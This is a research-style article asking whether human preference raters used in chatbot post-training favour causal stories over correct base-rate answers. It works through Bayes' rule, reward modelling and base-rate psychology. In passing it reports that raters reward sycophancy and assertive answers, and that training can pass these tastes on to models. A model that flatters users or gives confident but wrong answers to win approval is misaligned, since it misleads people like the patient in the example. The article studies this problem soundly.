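# Do human preference raters reward narrative explanations over correct statistical answers?

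## What are raters choosing between, and what does their choice train?

The language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The training after that is called post-training, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. For part of post-training, developers rely on raters, people who read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Many thousands of these choices teach the model what kind of answer people like.

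A narrative explanation links particular events or traits into a causal story, while a statistical answer uses frequencies in a group to estimate a probability for the case. Psychologists have long found that a coherent account of a single case can make people overlook how common such cases are. If raters do the same, they would favour narrative explanations even when the statistical answer is correct, and training on their choices would pass that preference on to the model. No published study appears to have tested this directly on the choices that train chatbots, so the evidence has to come from related measurements and from the psychology of judgement.

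### A positive test and three answers

Suppose 1% of people who come for routine screening have a certain disease. The test is positive for 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and 9% of those who do not (its false-positive rate). A patient who tests positive gives a chatbot these figures and asks whether she is ill. She adds that she has been tired since the spring, sleeps badly and has had a hard year at work.

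The 1% is the base rate: how common the disease is in the relevant group, before anyone considers a detail of the single case. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines it with the test result. The vertical bar stands for "given":

P(ill | positive) = P(ill) × P(positive | ill) / [P(ill) × P(positive | ill) + P(healthy) × P(positive | healthy)]

= 0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%

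Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, convert the same breast cancer screening figures into counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 9%. An older version of the problem, which *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* traces to a study of physicians by Eddy, uses a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%, giving a 7.8% chance of cancer after a positive test.

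Most people expect a much higher figure from a test this good. The figure is low because the disease's base rate is low. If 10% of those screened had the disease, the same positive result would mean a 53% chance of illness, and if half had it, the chance would be 91%.

Bayes' rule in terms of odds shows how much the patient's other details should change the probability that she is ill. Before the test, the odds that she is ill are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as common among the ill as among the healthy, so it multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 99, which is 9%, as before. Any further detail multiplies the odds in the same way, provided it is linked to the test result only through the illness. If tiredness, bad sleep and a hard year at work are exactly as common among healthy people as among the ill, they multiply the odds by one. Such details are undiagnostic. They may be true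 and may matter a great deal to the patient, but they don't change the probability. A symptom five times as common among the ill would raise the odds to 50 to 99, or about 34%.

Here are three answers that the chatbot might give. One of them, the strain story, makes full use of the undiagnostic details:

> You have been under pressure all year, and it has worn you down. First you were tired, then you started sleeping badly, and now a positive test explains both. I am sorry to say that you are probably ill.

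The bare figure is as short as an answer can be:

> About 9%.

The counted story arrives at the same number by way of a scene:

> Of 1,000 people who take this test, ten have the disease, and nine of those ten test positive. The other 990 are healthy, but 89 of them also test positive. So 98 people get the same worrying letter as you, and nine of them are ill. Your chance of being ill is about 9%.

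An answer can tell a story or not, and be correct or not, in any combination. For example, a bare "about 90%" tells no story and is wrong when the person giving it has mistaken a medical test's sensitivity for the chance that someone who tests positive is ill.

| | Tells a story | Tells no story |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Counted story | Bare figure |
| Wrong | Strain story | "About 90%" |

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

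If most raters chose the strain story over the bare figure, they might prefer stories to statistics. Or they might believe that a positive result from a 90% test means illness, and so have picked the answer they thought was correct, whatever its form. The strain story is also longer and kinder. A single pair that differs in all these ways cannot show which difference decided their choice.

Comparing the counted story with the bare figure isolates form better, because both give 9%. If raters favour the counted story, they like something about the way it is told, and accuracy doesn't suffer. Comparing the strain story with the counted story tests whether raters notice the error when both answers are stories. Answering the title question requires both comparisons, because the worry is that a liking for stories might outweigh correctness.

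Even these pairs are imperfectly matched. The strain story is about one woman and the counted story is about a crowd, and raters may not find them equally appealing. Counts also make the arithmetic easier to follow, so a rater might choose the counted story because it let her check the answer. Feufel and colleagues give some idea of how much the format could matter. They gave 577 final-year medical students two problems from outside medicine. About a third solved the one stated in probabilities, while 68% solved the one stated in counts. After an hour's training, the figures were 64% and 89%. The problems also differed in content (one was about poisonous mushrooms, the other about a choir), so the format may not account for the whole gap. Still, many raters would probably struggle to verify a figure of 9% given on its own.

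A stricter experiment would compare a worked formula with a story of the same length. It would also include a correct story about this particular patient that mentions her tiredness, explains that healthy people are tired just as often, and concludes with the answer 9%.

### From a choice to a label

A preference label records which answer a rater chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes how developers obtain these labels. A developer usually hires a data company, and they agree on written instructions, which can run to many pages of priorities and corner cases. The raters then see a question or a whole conversation with two possible answers beneath it. In one common layout, they mark a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used an eight-point scale with no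 tie option in its early work. Some products also ask ordinary users, who might include the worried patient, which of two answers they prefer, though not every company trains on the result.

Much of what the rater thought is lost before training. Developers generally reduce the rating scale to a binary label, chosen or rejected, so a slight preference and a strong one can be recorded identically. The label also omits the reason for the choice. A rater who picks a narrative answer because it is correct produces the same label as one who picks it because it is pleasant to read.

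The label is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative on the screen. If a rater compares the strain story with the bare "about 90%" on a scale without ties, one wrong answer must be recorded as the preferred one. A "chosen" label therefore doesn't show that an answer is true, though a model can still learn something useful from the less bad of two answers.

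### From labels to a score

A pile of choices is not yet something a computer can train towards. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that assigns each answer a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater chooses one over the other:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives answer A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these chances. The formula can also be used to calculate the lead from raters' choices. If 60% of raters choose A, its lead must be about 0.4 points.

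Developers need scores for answers that no rater has seen, so they train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number. It reads the question with each of the two answers and gives each answer a score. The formula converts these scores into a predicted probability for the choice the rater made. If that probability is low, training adjusts the reward model to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences, and adds that the score stands for whatever aspects of an answer the raters were responding to. The training procedure does not treat correctness differently from any other aspect.

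The screening example shows what follows. Suppose, as a simplification, that telling a story adds n points to an answer's score and being correct adds c points. The formula then gives three gaps:

- The counted story leads the bare figure by n.
- The counted story leads the strain story by c.
- The strain story leads the bare figure by n − c, which is negative whenever correctness counts for more.

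If n = 0.5 and c = 1 (numbers invented for illustration), raters choose the counted story over the bare figure 62% of the time and over the strain story 73% of the time. They choose the strain story over the bare figure 38% of the time. A researcher who looked only at that last pair would correctly report that raters prefer correct statistics to wrong stories, but might wrongly conclude that raters don't favor stories. Telling a story multiplies the odds of being chosen by about 1.65 (this multiplier is called an odds ratio, and a value of 1 would mean no effect). If n were 1 and c were 0.5, raters would choose the strain story over the bare figure 62% of the time.

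The reward model learns how much raters value narrative and correctness from the pairs in its training data. If most of the correct answers in those pairs also tell a good story, the model has little basis for separating the two and may give high scores to stories that are wrong.

### From a score to a trained model

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into fitting the reward model and fine-tuning the chatbot against it. During fine-tuning, the chatbot answers a large set of questions and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats many times without a rater reading the answers, so a small bias in the labels can grow into a larger one in the chatbot.

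Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that direct preference optimization and its variants train the chatbot on the preference labels themselves. The chatbot still learns from the raters' choices and whatever tastes those choices reflect.

### Which training signals depend on taste

Not all post-training uses preferences. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) separates verifiable tasks, where a developer can check an answer against a definite truth, from non-verifiable ones, where the criteria are subjective. On verifiable tasks, a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on computer code. According to *Where and What to Reward?*, such rewards have become the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. Because it checks only the answer, a program looking for "9%"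 would give the bare figure and the counted story the same reward and the strain story none.

Preference labels don't have to reflect anyone's taste. Lambert describes math pairs that developers build automatically, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. These pairs look like a rater's choices, and the Bradley–Terry formula treats them the same way, but a preference for narrative played no part in creating them.

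Answers to open-ended questions are harder to verify. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make tasks verifiable wherever they can, but acknowledges that they mostly can't do this for general helpfulness. Developers still use learned reward models there. Lambert reports that reasoning models, which developers train heavily on checkable problems, still go through large amounts of RLHF.

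Rubrics, which fall between the two, are lists of separate criteria that an LLM judge, a language model standing in for a rater, uses to score each answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents them as a way to extend training to tasks where answers aren't simply right or wrong, though the results depend heavily on the quality of the judge. LLM judges also supply plain preference labels, in large part because they cost less. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert estimates that a preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. He says model feedback has become the default in much of this work, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. How those laboratories balance human and model feedback is not public.

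The patient's question, as she typed it with all three figures, is a mathematics problem that a program could mark. Real patients seldom supply the prevalence of a disease. They write that they are tired and have had a positive test, and they ask what it means. That question has a right answer, or at least a range of defensible ones, but the developer has no answer key. It is therefore likely to go to a rater who judges by what sounds convincing, even though Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls preferences "what we reach for when there is no right answer" and gives the example of choosing between two poems about a goldfish. The same is true of many questions about single cases, such as whether a new business will survive or why a child is doing badly at school. A taste for stories could do the most damage on these questions, because base rates matter and no program is checking the answers.

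Outsiders cannot simply look through the labels to see whether raters reward narrative explanations over correct statistical answers. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. The largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

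## What have raters' choices between AI answers shown so far?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no direct test of whether raters choose a causal story over a correct base-rate answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that ordinary human biases "likely also affect human rater preference judgments", which would make it harder for a reward model to learn what people really value. That argument is based on general research into judgement, not on a test with preference labels. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and Dhooghe (2026) found that narratives made people rely more on an AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. However, those people were making decisions with the AI's help, not choosing between two answers.

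None of these studies asked raters to choose between an appealing story and a correct statistical answer, but some tested similar choices. In the closest case, people compared two statistical analyses, and the one with better charts was sometimes the less correct. The next closest is a 2023 experiment that made answers sound more or less assertive and measured how many factual errors raters missed. Studies of citations are less similar, because they mostly test whether appearing to have evidence wins an answer more votes. The largest dataset is the least similar, since nobody checked whether its answers were true, but it contains the best evidence that raters care more about substance than about surface.

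### Better charts or better statistics

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where people upload a dataset, ask a question about it and receive two complete analyses by different AI models. The written reports average 13 pages. The site shows the analyses in random order and hides the models' names until the user votes for an analysis. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

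Users could also tick reasons for their choice, and did so in 1,751 votes. They ticked "More complete" in 61% of these, "More accurate" in 49% and "Better charts" in 32%. Users evidently care about accuracy, but a tick shows only that a report seemed accurate to them. The problems were the users' own and open-ended, so there was no answer key to check the reports against.

The researchers then measured nine features of each analysis and estimated how each was related to winning, holding constant the other eight and the competing models. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures was associated with 1.68 times the odds of winning. The odds ratio was 1.59 for running time and 1.58 for the number of tables. For the number of words it was 0.81, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. Tables consist largely of numbers, so these users showed no aversion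 to statistics as such.

Sun and colleagues gave 500 of the pairs to three LLM judges to compare their choices with users' votes. Each judge agreed with the user about two-thirds of the time. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), while GPT-5.6 Luna and MiMo V2.6 Pro each chose it in 29 (78%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose it in 25 (68%).

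One disagreement concerned a survival analysis, a method for estimating how long it takes until an event such as death or relapse. The user preferred the report with the stronger charts, but all three judges preferred the other one. Two of them praised that report for accounting for subjects who leave a study before the event happens, and for not assuming that two things are equivalent because they don't differ significantly. A reader looking for the main finding could easily miss both points.

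This is the most direct evidence so far on the title question, but it is weak. With only 37 pairs, the 95% interval around 40.5% runs from roughly 25% to 56%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 40.5% means the more correct report trails by about 0.4 points in score, with an interval from 1.1 points behind to 0.2 points ahead. Users may have strongly preferred good charts, or they may have had no preference. They probably did not favour the more correct report as heavily as the judges did.

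The judges' figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the judges also decided what counted as correct. A model that has called one report more correct is likely to vote for it, and no human statistician checked whether the model was right. LLM judges' preferences can also differ from people's. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers that used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, with answers in plain prose. Two human raters chose the formatted answer in 57% of their 60 verdicts, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. Sun and colleagues themselves warn that an automated judge that rewards stated limitations and qualifications may undervalue an analysis that communicates its findings well.

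The sample of 500 pairs that the judges saw may also be unrepresentative. The report with more figures won 70% of the time in those pairs, but 57% of the time across all 2,038 votes. Random sampling would be unlikely to produce this gap, and Sun and colleagues don't explain it. If charts decided a larger share of votes in the sample than on the whole site, 40.5% may be too low for the site.

Finally, a chart differs from a story because it usually displays many cases at once. That makes it more like the count of 1,000 screened patients than a story about one tired woman, and a good chart can help a reader reason from frequencies. The 37 pairs therefore suggest that attractive presentation can compete with correctness in statistical work, but they don't show that a narrative would do the same.

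### The errors raters miss

Raters who choose a wrong answer may not have noticed the error, or they may not care about it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran two experiments that help to separate these explanations in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. The experiments used models that are now several generations old, but their design is still unusual because the researchers checked the answers themselves.

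In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, the models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One group of paid raters checked 900 of these texts for ten kinds of error. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. False statements, and statements that misrepresented the material in the request, lowered it far less.

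The researchers also included some texts that a model had written for a different request. Pairing a text with the wrong request doesn't change whether its statements are true, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Raters still reported more factual errors in these texts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then influences how they judge each quality. A separate score for accuracy may therefore still reflect a rater's overall impression.

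In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to answer in either a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one. Raters again looked for errors, and this time the researchers carefully checked a subset of the texts for comparison. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Texts in which raters reported a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
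|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters' figure is more than half the researchers' figure for cautious texts, but less than a tenth of it for assertive texts. Raters also reported statements that misrepresented the request in only 2.6% of assertive texts, while the researchers found them in 19.3%, even though the raters' instructions asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

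The researchers' column is based on 300 texts divided among five tones (the other two used simple and complex language), or about 60 for each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two texts, so the experiment doesn't establish that assertive answers contain more errors. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks are not strictly unbiased. Neither problem could easily explain an elevenfold gap between what raters reported and what the researchers found.

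Assertive texts also earned better scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between perceived assertiveness and overall quality (1 would be a perfect correlation). This could mean that raters like an assertive tone, or that good answers seem more assertive to them. The researchers noted that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. They took this as tentative evidence that training passes raters' preference for assertiveness on to models, though the models differed in other ways too.

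The strain story from the screening example is also assertive, and its error should be even harder to catch than the ones in this experiment. A rater can look up a false date or a wrong ingredient, but each event in the strain story may be true. The mistake is in the conclusion drawn from those events, so looking them up won't reveal it.

### The look of evidence

Citations also help show whether raters reward appearance over substance, because a citation can look scholarly even if the source doesn't support the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on AI models that search the web and cite what they find. Users preferred answers with more citations. In a model of users' choices, irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage (a coefficient of 0.27) as citations that supported the claim (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect in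 either direction.

Researchers who vote on answers in their own field appear to be more discerning. *SciArena* (2025) collected scientists' votes on answers to questions about the scientific literature and found that they clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Length also mattered less to them, with a coefficient of 0.14, versus 0.33 in Search Arena and 0.25 in Chatbot Arena, the best-known public voting site.

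*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, using votes by 102 researchers. It separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer draws evenly on many sources and low when it repeatedly cites the same few. After controlling for length, how much of the content was unique to one answer, and which models wrote the answers, an advantage of one standard deviation in diversity went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while the same advantage in number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance.

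Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA, with votes by 31 PhD-level raters. The pattern was the same, with larger effects of 11.7 points in favour of diversity and 6.5 points against quantity. Some of these answers had numbered citations that did not match the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of winning. The mismatches did not affect four LLM judges of the same answers as strongly, although the judges were affected when the researchers deliberately corrupted the titles or years in the references.

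All of these are correlations. An answer with many diverse sources may be better in some way that the researchers did not measure, and the ResearchQA comparisons involve only two AI models. The contrast between the general public in Search Arena and the specialists in the other two datasets is still informative. The specialists knew the subject and had access to the cited sources. A careful reader can also spot a mismatched reference without opening any source. Checking whether a cited page supports a particular sentence takes longer, and Search Arena users may not have looked.

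None of these findings concern whether the answers were correct. A well-referenced answer can still neglect a base rate, and an answer that just says "about 9%" has no references even when it is correct.

### Does substance beat surface?

The best evidence against the worry comes from HUMAINE, an ongoing project by Prolific, which recruits paid participants for online research. Participants choose a subject and send each message to two unnamed models at once. They then say which model did better on each of four qualities, including task performance and trust, and which was better overall.

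*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), the project's scholarly account, covers an earlier wave of 28 models and 23,404 participants from 22 demographic groups in the US and UK. About 13% of the conversations were about health or medicine, and in about 10% participants sought personal advice, so the data must include many questions where base rates matter. Prolific's project report, *The State of HUMAINE*, has newer results, covering 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes up to June 2026.

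For 49,383 of those votes, Prolific used LLMs to score features of the conversations and calculated how an advantage of one standard deviation in each feature affected the odds of winning. Raters might reward a feature in itself, or they might prefer certain models that happen to have more of it, so the within-model odds ratios adjust for each model's overall strength to isolate the effect of the answers. This adjustment makes sense for correctness in particular, because *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found, in votes from a public arena, that most of the variation in factual accuracy is between answers by the same model. The last column converts the within-model odds ratio into the chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

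| Feature of the answer | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio within models | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Better calibration | not given | 0.91 | 48% |

Prolific also compared wins by more effective answers that were neither longer nor more flattering with wins by less effective answers that were longer or more flattering. The first kind was 2.5 times as common. This ratio should have been much lower if raters were as easily swayed by length or flattery as critics of preference data fear.

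The finding deserves weight because it comes from tens of thousands of votes by ordinary people on subjects they chose themselves, and the effect of substance remains after adjusting for model strength. It is also consistent with a smaller study, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), in which the correctness scores came from a separate source, an LLM judge. Raters saw two conversations about the same question, along with the background material. When they preferred one, they chose the answer the judge had scored as more correct in 41 of 57 cases (72%). They rated another 39 pairs equally good.

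But substance has only a narrow lead over sycophancy in HUMAINE. On the additive Bradley–Terry scale, one standard deviation of substance is worth 0.25 points and one of sycophancy 0.11 points. If the two effects add up, an answer that is one standard deviation ahead in substance and one behind in sycophancy would win about 53% of the time. If it were two behind in sycophancy, its chances would be almost even. Raters can therefore reward substance more than surface on average and still choose the worse answer when its surface advantage is large enough.

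The margin may also be shrinking. Prolific reports that answers won on substance more often than on surface qualities by about 10 percentage points in mid-2025, but by only about 6 in 2026. It attributes the change to the best models becoming more alike in substance, so that surface qualities more often decide which answer wins.

A more serious problem is that the measure of "substance" doesn't check whether answers are true. Petrova and colleagues explain that in the earlier wave, an LLM rated how far each conversation had accomplished what the user wanted, on a five-grade scale from complete failure to exceeding expectations. It placed 93% of the conversations in the top two grades. If a patient asks whether she is ill and gets a clear, sympathetic but wrong answer, the LLM may still rate the conversation highly. It would mark the answer down only if it worked out the probability itself.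 HUMAINE therefore shows that people prefer answers that seem to give them what they wanted, which is reassuring about flattery and padding but leaves open whether they prefer correct statistics.

Answers whose stated confidence better matched the evidence did slightly worse with raters, which fits other signs that raters dislike hedging words. Prolific also describes a "reasoning paradox" in which models that reason at length before answering get top marks from the LLM scorers for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness, but rank in the bottom half on preference. People seem to find these models careful and clinical.

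One of Prolific's other features, grounding in the user's situation, is closer to narrative than anything in the table. It means that the answer addresses this person's particular case. Its odds ratio is 1.21, or 1.17 after adjusting for substance. Prolific counts such grounding as a mark of quality, which it often is. In the screening example, though, the strain story is the most personal answer. If raters reward personal grounding for its own sake, the strain story has a small advantage over the correct counted story, although a correct story about the same patient could earn that advantage too.

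HUMAINE's figures also need care because of how Prolific produced and interpreted them. LLMs scored the features, so the figures would not show an error that fooled both the scorer and the rater. Prolific says sycophancy has a higher odds ratio in the pooled votes because weak models happen to be sycophantic, but that should make the pooled figure lower. Prolific also sells rater recruitment, so the finding that ordinary people have good taste is good for its business. However, the report also includes unwelcome findings, such as the reward for sycophancy, and warns developers against training on the raw votes.

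### Length, and what it stands for

HUMAINE's finding that length does not help contradicts much earlier work. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people from many countries rated 29,347 answers on a scale from 1 to 100. Of the twelve features it measured, length was the most strongly associated with ratings among answers to the same question. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. Cautious phrases made almost no difference.

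The age of the models may explain much of the disagreement. Answers in PRISM had a capped length and a median of 57 words, so a longer one probably contained something the shorter one lacked. By 2026, chatbots often wrote far more than people wanted. Participants in HUMAINE complained of "walls of text" even when they chose the more thorough model. An effect that looks like a fixed human bias in one dataset can disappear when the answers change, and a preference for narrative could too.

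Chen and colleagues also examined what made people believe an answer was "factual and informative". People saw longer answers as more factual. The density of numbers and names, the closest measure of statistical content in the data, had almost no association with perceived factuality once the researchers controlled for the other features. This measure doesn't distinguish a relevant base rate from an irrelevant date, but the result suggests that adding figures to an answer is not enough to make people see it as more factual.

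### When raters can check

Raters do well in some settings and badly in others, plausibly because some answers are easier to test than others. On *BigCodeArena* (2025), a voting site for computer code, users can test both programs by running them. Two experienced programmers later re-judged 470 of the comparisons without knowing the original votes. One agreed with 80% of the votes and the other with 86%, and they agreed with each other 83% of the time, so the site's users agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. This agreement does not prove that the preferred programs were correct.

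Ease of checking could also explain the results from the specialists who penalised mismatched references and the raters who had the background material in front of them. Checking would have been much harder for Hosking and colleagues' raters, who would have had to look up each confident claim, and for DSArena's users, who would have had to audit the methods behind a long report. No experiment has varied the ease of checking while keeping the people and the answers the same, so differences in expertise or motivation could also be responsible.

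To find the error in a wrong story about a positive test, a rater must realise that the base rate matters and combine it correctly with the test result. Most of the medical students in Feufel and colleagues' study could not do this when the figures were given as probabilities. The rater also has no code to run and no broken reference that would alert her to the error.

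## When do people ignore base rates in their own judgements?

A rater who would get a problem wrong herself is less likely to recognise the right answer. If she believes that a positive test means the patient is probably ill, "about 9%" will look wrong to her and the strain story will seem sensible. Psychologists have studied such beliefs for half a century, but in most of their experiments people estimated probabilities and did not compare written answers. The results therefore mainly indicate what a rater is likely to think before she reads either answer.

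### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that the numbers were reversed. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random from the hundred, and estimated how likely each man was to be an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The researchers promised a bonus for estimates close to those of an expert panel.

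We can test whether people used the base rates without knowing exactly how strongly Jack's hobbies point to engineering. A description should multiply the starting odds by the same factor in both groups. The odds of someone being an engineer started at 70 to 30 in one group and 30 to 70 in the other, so the final odds should differ by a factor of (70/30) / (30/70) = 5.44, whatever the description. If people told there were 30 engineers put Jack's chances of being one at 50%, people told there were 70 should have put them at about 84%. The averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%.

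The participants understood the base rate. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, the two groups typically gave the correct answers, 30% and 70%. One of the five descriptions was of Dick, a married 30-year-old man who is able, motivated and well liked. Kahneman and Tversky wrote it to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers, so, like the tired patient's bad sleep, it should have left the answers at 30% and 70%. Instead, the median answer was 50% in both groups. Some people may have meant "I can't tell", but they still dropped a base rate that they would have used if they had known less about him.

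People also seem to ignore base rates when they distrust the description they are given. In another part of the study, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., who is orderly, unsociable and fond of corny puns, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The sketch came from a type of personality test that the students thought would identify the right field only 23% of the time. Their rankings almost perfectly matched another group's rankings of how similar Tom was to a typical student in each field. Kahneman and Tversky called this judging by representativeness, which means estimating how probable something is from how well the case fits a stereotype.

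### Linda and the more detailed forecast

Using base rates takes some arithmetic, but people also break a much simpler rule, that two things cannot be more probable together than either one is alone. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option. When the description said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

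One version of the experiment resembles a rater's task. The researchers gave 58 students two arguments and asked which was more convincing. The valid one was that some bank tellers are not feminists and Linda could be one of them. The invalid one was that she resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Most students (65%) chose the invalid argument, which in Bradley–Terry terms is a lead of about 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.2. This doesn't settle whether raters reward narrative explanations over correct statistical answers, because the invalid argument appeals to resemblance and tells no causal story. Students did better when the subject was a bet on rolls of a die, where 76% of 88 endorsed the valid argument.

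Other problems in the same article do involve causes. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey had included a Mr F., chosen at random, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the longer statement. A different group chose between "Mr F. has had a heart attack" and "Mr F. has had a heart attack and Mr G. is over 55", where Mr G. was an unrelated man. Only 29% of them chose the longer statement. Each fact on its own was as probable as before, so the link between age and heart attacks probably accounts for much of the difference.

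The same thing happens with forecasts. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate the probability of various events in the following year. Some saw only the event, while others also saw a possible cause. The table gives the geometric means of their estimates.

| Event | Added cause | Who judged | Event alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
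| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The forecasters were 115 participants in an international congress on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. They judged an invasion together with a diplomatic break to be more than three times as likely as the break alone, although a break can also happen in many other ways. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to a lawyer guessing at a motive, which makes the case more coherent but can only make it less probable. Similarly, a chatbot could seem more credible if it predicts that a new business will fail because its founders will quarrel than if it predicts only that the business will fail.

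### The taxicab problem

A cab hits someone at night and drives away. In this city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

P(Blue | witness says Blue) = 0.15 × 0.80 / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%

For every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue, but would also call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. Most of the "Blue" reports would therefore be wrong. *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect* (Sloman, 2003) gives the median answer as 80%, which is the witness's reliability.

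In *Evidential impact of base rates*, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) distinguish such "incidental" base rates from "causal" ones. In their causal version of the problem, the two companies are the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of accidents. The calculation and the correct answer are the same, but the median answer fell to 60%, about halfway between neglecting the base rate and using it fully. Unlike the old wording, the new wording suggests that Green's drivers are reckless, which would help to explain why this particular cab hit someone. *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs* quotes Kahneman's later comment that, with the old wording, "a mind that is hungry for causal stories finds nothing to chew on".

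This finding is the most relevant to narrative explanations because it implies that people who prefer causal explanations can still use statistics that suggest a cause. But it is not robust. When Sloman gave people both versions, the difference between them did not reappear, although people's beliefs about what was causally relevant still predicted their answers reasonably well.

### Why a cause might help

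Psychologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offer a more precise explanation. They argue that people first work out what causes what, then try to fit the given figures into that picture, and make errors when a figure doesn't fit. In the screening problem, the base rate fits easily because it is how often the disease occurs, but the false-positive rate is harder to place because the problem gives no cause for false positives.

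To test this, they wrote a screening problem in which 2% of women have breast cancer, most of those with cancer test positive, and a woman without cancer has a 6% chance of testing positive. A woman who tests positive therefore has about a 25% chance of having cancer. Of the people whose answers seemed to neglect the base rate, most said 94%, which suggests that they mistook the 6% for the share of positive results that are wrong. Another group read a version in which 6% of women without cancer have a harmless cyst that looks like a tumour on the X-ray. This gives the false positives a cause but leaves the arithmetic and the wording of the base rate unchanged. In this group, 31 of 79 people answered correctly, compared with 16 of 76 in the first group, and only 3 seemed to neglect the base rate, compared with 19.

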